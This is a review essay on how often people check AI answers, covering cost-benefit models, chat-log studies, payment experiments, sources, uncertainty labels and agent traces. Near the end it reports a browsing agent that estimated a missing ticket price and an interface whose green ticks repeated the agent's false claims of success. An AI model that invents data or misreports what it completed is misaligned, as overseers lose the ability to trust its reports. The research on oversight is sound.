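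Huang and colleagues use a set of chest X-ray diagnoses to show how real data could supply the model's figures. They take one clinician and 38 cases, and count a case as right only if all 14 diagnoses match those of experts. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. The AI got 14 right by itself. The model predicts faster and slightly worse results for someone who delegates and checks poorly, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. The calculation also assumes that the clinician delegated every case, but the clinician may have read the X-rays as usual and only glanced at the AI's answers. Huang and colleagues do not present the exercise as a test of the model.

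### When people misjudge the odds

The case for leaving answers unchecked depends on the accuracy of estimates that are mostly guesses. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who overestimate the AI delegate more and lower the quality of their work in more situations. Workers who underestimate it do more by hand, so they miss some of its benefits but also avoid some of its harms.

One of these two mistakes can waste far more time than the other. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which an error becomes steadily less likely to stay hidden the longer a person looks. In its example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile if the AI makes errors in more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of its drafts. Above that rate, the best length for a check grows with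 the logarithm of the error rate, from about nine minutes when 5% of drafts are wrong to about twelve when 10% are.

A more accurate AI doesn't at first reduce errors in the finished work. Someone who knows the AI's true error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves, so errors still get through in about 0.85% of drafts. They become rarer only once the AI is good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making checking easier, by contrast, reduces both the errors that get through and the total cost.

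If the AI's true error rate is above 8.5% and a worker believes it is only a tenth as high, the worker saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A worker who thinks the AI is wrong ten times as often as it is loses only about seven minutes. These numbers depend on the assumed pattern of search, but under any pattern, too much trust never leads to longer checks or fewer missed errors. People who are unsure how often an AI is wrong should therefore lean towards checking more than their best guess would justify.

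Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer acts on a false error rate, using language models as the reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs written by a smaller model, each with nine figures about three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes of work and each error that reached the client as ten hours lost. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

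When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it mostly followed this arithmetic. At a rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and at 10% and above it always checked every line. It rarely made a partial check, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then planted an error in 30% of drafts but told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average than when it reviewed the same drafts knowing the true rate, and it made none in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the figures in its instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of losses. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer described the rate as unverified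 but still checked nothing.

Skipping the check was the right decision given the stated error rate of 3%, because a full check would have taken 27 minutes to prevent an expected loss of 18. The reviewer reasoned well enough from a false premise, and it corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error. The test covered one model that was told in advance how much time checks and errors would take, and Lijo states that it "says nothing directly about people". People rarely receive both an error rate and a list of these times, and they may distrust a stated rate more than this model did, or ignore it.

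The closest human evidence in Lijo's paper is ambiguous. He reanalyses an experiment in which consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes, and those who also received an overview of how to prompt it were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much. Or they may have known it could be wrong and decided that an experiment wasn't worth much checking, which would have been reasonable for them. Lijo points out that the published data can't separate these explanations, but that an experiment could do so by telling participants the AI's error rate or varying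 the stakes.

A user can get a sound estimate of the error rate only by checking. To be 95% confident that an AI is wrong on fewer than 0.85% of drafts, as in Lijo's first example, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. For the 4.5% threshold in his test, about 67 clean drafts would be enough. The smaller model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so a reviewer could reasonably have stopped checking it at those stakes, but only because Lijo had checked all 140.

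## How often people check, and whether rewards and feedback change it

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) found that when people replied to a chatbot's claim or recommendation that someone could check, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. They used two large collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people made public from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations whose users opted in. A language model labeled 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, and in 368,644 of them the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

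The figure combines two acts, which Biswas and Lin call checking and challenging. Checking meant asking the chatbot for evidence or confirmation, for example with "Are you sure?", while users who challenged it said that the answer was wrong or proposed another one. Someone who proposes a correction may have checked the answer elsewhere or may already have known better. The paper does not give the overall split between the two acts, but it does report what users did after each kind of reply.

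| Previous reply | Next reply: accepted | Asked for support | Disputed | Did not engage with a checkable claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 64.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Asked for support | 43.8% | 21.9% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Disputed | 39.9% | 10.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |
| Did not engage | 39.9% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 44.2% |

If first replies resemble later ones, these percentages imply that users asked for support on about 12% of checkable answers and disputed about 17%.

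The true rate of checking could be higher, because neither collection records clicks on sources or searches outside the chat. A user who opened another tab, found that the answer was right and carried on counts as accepting it. Only 1.33% of the saved answers contained a web address that users could follow, although the exports may have dropped sources that appeared on screen.

The share of all answers that users question in the chat must be lower than 28.7%, because Biswas and Lin left out answers that drew no reply, and most conversations probably end with one. Adding one such answer for each of the 98,007 conversations lowers the rate to about 24%, assuming the same proportion was checkable. Counting conversations with only one answer would lower it further.

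The labels are also imperfect. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels, 92% of "challenging" and 81% of "accepting". Nobody measured how many requests for support the model missed.

Users questioned or disputed answers far more often in some conversations than in others. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, the tenth where users did this most had them challenging at least 71% of those answers. That tenth included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. The cost-benefit view could explain this difference, because a program that crashes reveals a wrong answer with almost no effort from the user, which an essay seldom does. But the chatbots may also have made more mistakes on technical questions, and Biswas and Lin did not measure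 whether answers were right.

Questioning one answer did not strongly lead users to question the next. Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the following one, but most of this gap came from differences between conversations. Within a conversation, the estimated change ranged from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 8, depending on the method.

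People also didn't question answers less as models improved. In WildChat, users questioned or disputed 20.1% of checkable answers from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34.8% of those from a version of GPT-4o, a newer model. If people matched their checking to the AI's accuracy, they should have questioned the newer model less often. But the comparison is loose, because people may have brought different and harder tasks to the newer model.

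### Clicks, searches and pasted text

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to ask nine AI systems questions and judge the accuracy of the answers. Without mentioning references to the students, the researchers recorded how often they hovered over or clicked them, which chat logs leave out. ChatGPT had the highest rates of the nine systems, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 on a 5-point scale, even for systems with poor references.

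Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate or to rank the systems. The students were also told to judge accuracy, so people without that instruction might click even less. It is also unclear from the paper's account of the study whether the rates are shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if its 12% rate is a share of references, the students opened about one source per answer, which would be a reasonable effort. If it is a share of answers, they opened no sources for about seven answers in eight.

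Counting clicks on references may also miss most of the checking people do. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who wanted to check the chatbot's answers went to a search engine. The answers always came with working links, but those links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited.

They also tended to check either every answer or none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 for none. The other 54, about a quarter, did so for only some questions.

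This pattern counts against the idea that everyone accepts answers by default, since two-fifths of the participants looked something up every time. They may have been unusually diligent, because they had installed a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited and had a "Web Search" button on every question page. The pattern also suggests that participants didn't weigh effort against reward afresh for each question, though someone who did might still have made the same decision six times. Each right answer earned the same £0.10, every question came with an answer from the same chatbot, and the researchers had chosen all six questions because sources conflicted.

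Yazan and colleagues conclude that whether people check depends mainly on what they already think of chatbots. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites. People were also more likely to visit them when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. The direction of cause is unclear in both cases, because participants rated each question's difficulty for the chatbot after answering it and reported their trust only at the end. The chatbot was wrong on half the questions, so people who looked things up may have discovered its errors and come to trust chatbots less.

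People were not detectably more or less likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong. Choosing which answers to check helps only if it leads people to check wrong answers more often than right ones. The estimate is imprecise because people who always or never checked provided no information about this difference. The data are consistent with anything from wrong answers lowering the odds of a visit by about 40% to raising them by about 60%.

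People can also look busy without checking much. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 77 people used a chatbot to complete a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted false information into the chatbot's answers. They logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, grouped similar sequences of these actions, and compared the groups by how much false information ended up in each person's final work.

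People who accepted little of the chatbot's false information tended to read the task carefully at the start, work more independently after verifying the chatbot's response, and edit text after pasting it. Those who accepted more often skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the statement anyway. In Biswas and Lin's data, such a question could count as checking.

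These patterns are correlations, and the task encouraged copying because the researchers set time limits that participants would need the chatbot's help to meet. Someone short of time may choose to copy a whole section because editing it would leave another part undone, or may copy it because copying has become automatic.

Records like these are still uncommon. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people doubt an AI's answer, verify it, and then rely on it. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine doubt. Most experiments therefore show that people accepted a wrong answer, but not whether they suspected it or tried to check it and failed.

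### What people say they do

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they rely on AI output without verifying its accuracy. It also cites the EY AI Sentiment Index for 2025, in which fewer than a third of users, and 27% of those in Germany, said they regularly verify AI-generated content.

These are percentages of people, whereas Biswas and Lin's 28.7% is a percentage of replies, so its closeness to "fewer than a third" is a coincidence. If a third of users checked every answer and the rest checked none, the survey figure would be 33%. If everyone checked a third of their answers, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on what each person considered regular checking.

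People may also misjudge their own habits. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said about using AI with what others did, on 24 short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI for 33% of tasks. A separate group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. For five tasks, an average of only 2.3% of the first group chose AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group used it.

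The study measured whether people used AI, not whether they checked its answers. But if people underestimate how often they hand simple arithmetic to AI, they could easily overestimate how often they verify an answer. Survey respondents often say they check more when the stakes are high. Experiments have not yet confirmed this for different kinds of content, because none of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared a risky subject with a less risky one in the same design.

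### Paying people to be right

If people accept AI answers by default, paying them should make little difference, so payment tests this more directly than observing their habits does. A fair test also needs a wrong answer that people could catch if they tried, since a reward can't help someone who has no way to tell that the answer is wrong.

The maze studies met that condition, and a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent reduced overreliance. Shaw and Nave ran a related test with puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. The best-known puzzle in the original test asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents. Checking it takes a few seconds, since a ten-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. Puzzles like this one need no outside source, so anyone who can do the sum can check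 a supplied answer with little effort.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) gives a total of nearly 10,000 trials for their three experiments, or about seven puzzles per person. On some trials the AI was accurate, and on others it was wrong. The gap in people's accuracy between these trials had an effect size of 0.81 on a scale called Cohen's *h*, defined as

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂,

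where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two proportions. If the two lay equally far above and below 50%, a value of 0.81 would mean about 70% right with an accurate AI and 30% with a faulty one. Using the AI also made people more confident, even after errors.

The third experiment paid people for each right answer and gave them feedback. This changed their overall performance, but a faulty AI still reduced their accuracy, as it did under time pressure in the second experiment. Payment and feedback helped more when people had an accurate AI than when they had no AI.

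Shaw and Nave interpret the pattern as cognitive surrender. Errors persisted even though the puzzles were easy to check, which favours the view that people must be made to think. Someone who wants the money and can check in seconds should seldom accept a wrong answer. The cost-benefit view can explain the result only if people were very reluctant to think for even a few seconds, or if they believed the AI was almost always right.

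However, the fact that payment and feedback did not eliminate overreliance is little evidence for or against the idea that people decide whether to check. The cost-benefit view predicts only that overreliance should fall as rewards rise, and in the maze studies too it fell but did not vanish. The relevant measure is how much less often people accepted wrong answers when they had money at stake, but this is hard to interpret when payment is combined with feedback. Payment raises the value of a right answer, while feedback shows people that the AI makes mistakes and lowers their estimate of its accuracy. Either could make checking seem more worthwhile, and feedback could also interrupt a habit by telling people that they had just got something wrong.

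Differences between people point towards the forcing view more clearly. Participants surrendered more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the meal experiment, however, people who enjoyed thinking accepted the AI's wrong ingredient more often. The results may differ because the puzzles measure the tendency to question an attractive first answer, and people who enjoy thinking are likely to be better at that. But the cost-benefit view also predicts that people who dislike thinking will surrender more, because they find checking more unpleasant.

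### Payment and "I don't know"

People who cannot check an answer can still decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice from an AI made people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy.

Its fourth study, with 853 people in the analysis, gives the clearest test. Participants answered questions with or without AI advice, and with or without payment for accuracy. The paid groups saw a reminder of the payment rule beside each question. The researchers drew the advice at random from a fixed set of recorded outputs from a language model called Step 3.5 Flash. In the earlier studies, participants chose whether to consult the AI, so those determined to give an answer might have consulted it more. The fourth study removed that difference by showing the advice automatically.

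Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often when they had no AI, and that AI advice would weaken this effect. Let *A* be 1 when a person sees advice and 0 otherwise, and let *P* be 1 when accuracy earns money and 0 otherwise. Their model of how often someone says "I don't know" is then

*S* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*P* + *b*₃*AP*.

Payment changes the rate by *b*₂ for people without advice and by *b*₂ + *b*₃ for people with it. The prediction was that *b*₂ would be positive and *b*₃ negative.

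A negative *b*₃ is possible whether or not people choose to rely on the advice. For example, payment might raise "I don't know" answers from 40% to 50% without AI, and from 4% to 8% with it. The effect in percentage points would be smaller with AI, as predicted, even though payment doubled the rate. The effect of payment with AI, *b*₂ + *b*₃, should be close to zero if people accept advice without considering it, and clearly positive if they weigh the risk. The finding in the title comes from comparing paid people with and without advice, and it can hold in either case.

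Giving an answer can also be the sensible decision. Suppose a right answer earns a dollar, a wrong one loses a dollar and "I don't know" earns nothing. Answering then earns money on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. A person who has no idea should say "I don't know", but they should answer after seeing advice from an AI that they believe is right 80% of the time. They will sometimes follow wrong advice, but can still expect to earn an average of 60 cents per question. To show that advice makes people too willing to answer, a study must compare how often they answer with how often they could expect the advice to be right.

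How often people say "I don't know" also doesn't measure how often they check, because a person who stops saying it might have examined the advice and found it convincing, or might not have examined it at all. Recording how long people spent on each question would help distinguish these possibilities, as would letting them pay a small fee for a source.

Much larger rewards did not help when checking was hard. In Recchia and colleagues' study of law, surgery and Lojban, people who could earn a $15 bonus for most of their correct answers still tended to become more confident in the AI's wrong answers after researching them. The 50-cent bonus did reduce overreliance on mazes, where a wrong path visibly crosses a wall. The contrast supports Fok and Weld's point that motivation helps only when a person can recognise the error, although the two studies differed in many other ways.

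### Whether people know what AI saves them

Even someone who weighs costs and benefits can decide badly by misjudging them. In their second study, Yu and colleagues asked some people to predict how much time and mental effort the short tasks would take. The researchers randomly assigned other people to do the tasks alone or with AI.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
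| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| **Time saved by AI** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |
| Effort alone, on a 7-point scale | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved by AI** | **0.90** | **0.62** |

People predicted their own speed well but expected the AI to be about twice as fast as it was. They spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing a prompt, longer than they spent on the response. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI took ten seconds longer than people without it. The optimism was specific to AI, since people expected help from another participant to save only about 11 seconds.

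In the earlier condition for engaging, (*q* − *a*) × *B* > *c* − *r*, people underestimate *r*, the effort of relying on AI, if they think it is faster than it is. They overestimate *c*, the effort of doing the task themselves, if they think the task is harder than it is. Both mistakes make relying on AI look better than it is. This is evidence against the view that unchecked answers usually reflect a sound judgment about effort, at least for tasks as small as these. It is still consistent with the claim that people respond to effort as they perceive it. Participants used AI on 57% of the harder versions and 38% of the easier ones, as that claim predicts.

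Yu and colleagues describe much of this use as inefficient, saving no meaningful time or effort. Their randomized comparison supports this claim better for time than for effort. People with AI reported an average effort of 1.74, compared with 2.36 for those without it, and someone who dislikes mental arithmetic may be happy to spend ten extra seconds to avoid it. In the first study, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone, but they had chosen to use it, perhaps because they found the tasks harder.

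The results relate only indirectly to checking. People who expect AI to save them almost a minute may be unwilling to spend that minute checking its answer, because doing so would cancel the time saved, but the study did not test this. A follow-up could tell half of the participants how little time the AI actually saves and measure whether they check its answers more often than the other half.

### What happens with repeated use

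In the short run, experience with AI made such mistakes worse. In their third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either alone or with AI, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on two more easy tasks. People who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that the later tasks were faster to do alone.

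Because the assignment was random, the first two tasks must have caused the difference. An increase of almost 17 points after only two tasks fits either a quickly formed habit or a choice based on poor information. People who had just used the AI knew how to work it and had felt the reduced effort, but they weren't shown how their time compared with what they would have needed alone. An experiment that showed them this comparison would separate the two explanations, because a habit should persist after people see that they are losing time, whereas a mistaken estimate should change.

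A longer study found that some people gradually became more accepting of the AI's answers. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes research that Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab presented in 2026. The researchers followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and their images were real. People were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them. By the fourth week, however, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better at the task.

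The researchers analysed participants' behaviour qualitatively and labelled a fifth of them, about 13 people, "Dependency Developers". These people gradually moved from working things out themselves to passively accepting what the chatbot told them. MIT News mentions no comparison group that went four weeks without a chatbot, so fatigue or harder items might explain part of the decline in unaided accuracy.

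The drift has at least two possible explanations. People may have lost the habit of examining each item, as advocates of cognitive forcing would expect. Or they may have learned that the chatbot was usually right and reasonably stopped making the effort, since the chatbot did make them more accurate. If the second explanation is correct, people who saw more chatbot errors should have drifted less.

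Even sensible reliance on AI could make later checking less worthwhile. If people lose skill, the accuracy they can reach by engaging (*q*) falls, and so does the gain from checking, even though the AI has not improved and a check takes no less effort. A person who weighs effort and benefit correctly on each occasion could therefore check less and less, and lose the ability to notice when the AI is wrong. The rule for when a check is worthwhile leaves out this future loss because it treats each answer separately.

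Participants did better on their own later when the chatbot had asked guiding questions than when it had supplied answers, although the questions slowed them down at the time. This association fits the forcing view, but guiding questions also give people practice at the task, which could improve their later accuracy without making them more inclined to check.

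## Whether sources, uncertainty marks and reasoning traces help people catch errors

Chatbot companies can't pay users to be right, but they can change what appears with each answer. Many products now show an explanation, links to sources, a sign of how sure the model is, or a record of the AI's steps. Any of these could lower verification cost. If they work as well as the highlighted path did on hard mazes, they should reduce overreliance without making people reject more correct answers.

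### Explanations and source links

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight questions, each with a response from a fictitious AI called Theta. Every question had two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Theta answered half the questions correctly, but the researchers did not tell participants this or give them feedback. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each of four forms: alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, and with both. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

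| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 32.8% | 21.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| Final answers right | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Opened a source when Theta was wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |
| Opened a source when Theta was right | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |

An explanation spares readers the work of finding reasons for an answer, but it made people accept more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong. With sources alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. The difference between these effects is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers almost to the level for answers with neither.

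The high rates in the first row partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right, so many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before they saw Theta's. Even when Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers did not ask participants for their own answer first, so the differences between columns are more informative than the rates themselves.

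Sources also look better than explanations here because Theta was wrong so often. Compared with an explanation alone, sources alone raised accuracy by 14.6 points when Theta was wrong and lowered it by 4.8 points when Theta was right. If people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers from a more accurate AI, the two aids would produce equal accuracy when the AI was right 14.6 ÷ (14.6 + 4.8), or about 75%, of the time. Above that, people would get more answers right with explanations, despite accepting more of the AI's wrong answers. At 80% AI accuracy, people would score about 66% with an explanation, 65% with sources, 69% with both and 58% with neither, compared with 80% if they copied every answer.

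Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. Those 45 account for 180 of the 318 responses in which anyone opened a link. Yazan and colleagues found a similar all-or-nothing pattern. People opened sources no more often when Theta was wrong, so any doubts they had did not lead them to the errors.

Opening a source helped modestly. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 20% for those who had no links. Some of this difference may be because careful people open more links. People who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, after spending about twice as long on the question.

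The links may partly explain why people missed errors. To find sources for a wrong answer, Kim and colleagues asked Perplexity why that answer was correct, then picked three of the five to ten links it gave at random. They judged the pages relevant and mostly accurate, but the three may not always have included a page that would have settled the question. Commercial chatbots could have a similar problem if they search for pages that support an answer they have already given.

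Readers could have caught some wrong answers in seconds, without a source, by reading the explanation closely. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so the difference may come from the three questions involved.

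### When the source takes longer to check

Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, varied the length of the source. They asked 917 people questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. The answers were in news videos. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants videos under a minute long and the other half videos of one to five minutes. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI that had processed them. For one group, the AI answered helpfully in the first two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the third.

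In that third round, people answered 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about long videos without watching the part that contained the answer. Only about 20% of these answers were right. People who watched the relevant part did nearly as well as people without an AI, scoring 9.4 points lower with short videos and 5.1 points lower with long ones.

The maze studies could not show whether an easier check leads more people to check or only helps them see the error. In the video study, people skipped the check more often when it took longer, but those who did check seem to have caught the AI's errors about as well with long videos as with short ones. This supports the cost-benefit view's claim that people check more when checking takes less effort. The evidence is weaker because people chose whether to watch, and because someone who opened a long video but gave up before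 the relevant part counted as not watching.

Some people did become suspicious of the false answers. With short videos, people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of questions when the AI was helpful and 15.7% when it gave false answers. With long videos, the rate rose only from 9.9% to 13.8%. People may be more likely to check an answer they doubt when checking takes less than a minute, although Møller and colleagues do not report a test of this difference.

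People did worse with a false answer from the AI than with no AI. Without an AI, people who skipped the relevant part of a long video were still right about half the time, from prior knowledge or other parts of the videos. A false answer from the AI cut that by about 32 percentage points. Yet average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5, with or without an AI.

The researchers suspect that video is harder to check than text, but they did not test a text version. They also did not test links that open a video at the right second, which would remove most of the difference in effort between checking short and long videos.

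### Marks of uncertainty

Sources help people check an answer, while uncertainty marks are meant to help them choose which answers to check. In the earlier example of 100 answers, checking only the doubtful ones was worthwhile because most of the errors were among the answers the user doubted. Uncertainty marks could point out doubtful answers to a user who has no doubts of their own.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested three kinds of mark on answers to medical questions from GPT-4o mini, a small model. One group saw a single percentage for the whole answer, estimated by the model itself. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the points for and against it, each with its own percentage. A third saw the words shaded in red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them when generating the answer. A fourth group saw no marks.

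| | No marks | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Right answers rejected | 17% | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| Final answers right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

No kind of mark significantly changed final accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often overall, much as Theta's explanations had. The shading may have failed to improve accuracy partly because it measures how predictable the wording is. A model that could equally well write "usually" or "typically" will split the probability between them even if the statement is true, and it may assign a high probability to the wording of a common myth.

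When each step carried a mark, people checked less overall, but they searched the web for 33.9% of the wrong answers and only 15.7% of the right ones. People without marks searched for 34.2% of answers, with no significant difference between right and wrong. If they searched equally often for both, the step marks roughly halved the search rate for right answers and barely changed it for wrong ones. That would explain why accuracy held steady although people checked less.

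People also clicked links more often for wrong answers (20.4%) than for right ones (11.8%). However, these two rates average about 16%, while the overall rate in the same group was 31.8%, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

People with step marks were not detectably faster, even though better-aimed checks should have saved them time. They may have spent the saved time reading the diagram. They were also less confident in their final answers, averaging 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for people without marks.

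It is unclear whether the marks could have helped more, because Villavicencio and colleagues chose answers that were evenly split between right and wrong and between high and low uncertainty. If high uncertainty was as common among right answers as among wrong ones, someone who trusted the marks completely would have caught no extra errors. In that case, people's searches might have been better aimed because the diagram showed points against the answer. The researchers also did not adjust the model's uncertainty estimates, though they knew such estimates tend to be overconfident. Their study is a fair test of marks that a company could easily add, but it doesn't show whether marks that reliably separate right answers from wrong ones would help.

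*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found that a confidence label can strongly sway people even when it carries no information. The researchers showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. Most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", and both levels appeared with correct and wrong answers.

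On a 5-point scale, people rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average when shown a sign of high confidence and 3.62 when shown a sign of low confidence. The same participants also gave correct answers an average of 3.77 and incorrect answers 3.62. The arbitrary confidence sign therefore affected ratings as much as whether the answer was correct, though both effects were small. Labels that only named sources did not significantly change perceived accuracy compared with no label.

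The physics question was to find the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons. The wrong version multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing. Anyone who remembered the formula could have spotted the error at once, but the researchers found no evidence that participants who saw a confidence sign told right from wrong any better on this question than on the others.

Participants could only look at a screenshot, so the experiment measured what they believed, not whether they would have checked. Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight AI users suggest how a label might discourage checking. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right, while others thought it described how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified the answer, so she would not need to.

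### Records of what an agent did

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by operating a web browser. People usually check its work using a trace, a record of its actions and its reasons for them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) tested traces from the browsing agent Magentic-UI in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

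In one task in the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The trace contained the information, but it was long and repetitive, and many participants looked mainly at the final result.

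The second study compared three shorter summaries of a trace. Participants who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps caught 39% of wrong results. Those who saw a short text with links to screenshots caught 52%, and those who saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions caught 65%. The list also took the longest to review. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking may reflect the tasks. Participants who accepted wrong results often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent's plan was sensible, but the plan can still fail at one step.

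For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the list. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a question mark meant that it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant a contradiction. Clicking an item led to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the results in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages and reproduce them exactly.

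| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right results rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Final judgments right, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new interface, but participants caught no more errors. The whole gain came from two fewer rejections of correct results, which could easily be chance. Participants caught errors about 15% faster, though with so few people this could also be chance. They were more confident when they missed an error, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

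The ticks may help explain this confidence. The researchers wrote the list by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so the interface showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A participant could review the list quickly but learn only that the agent had reported success.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, someone could confirm every sum and still accept a total based on an invented ticket price. Omissions are even harder to catch because a trace shows only the pages an agent visited, so a better page it never opened doesn't appear. One participant said he could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete.

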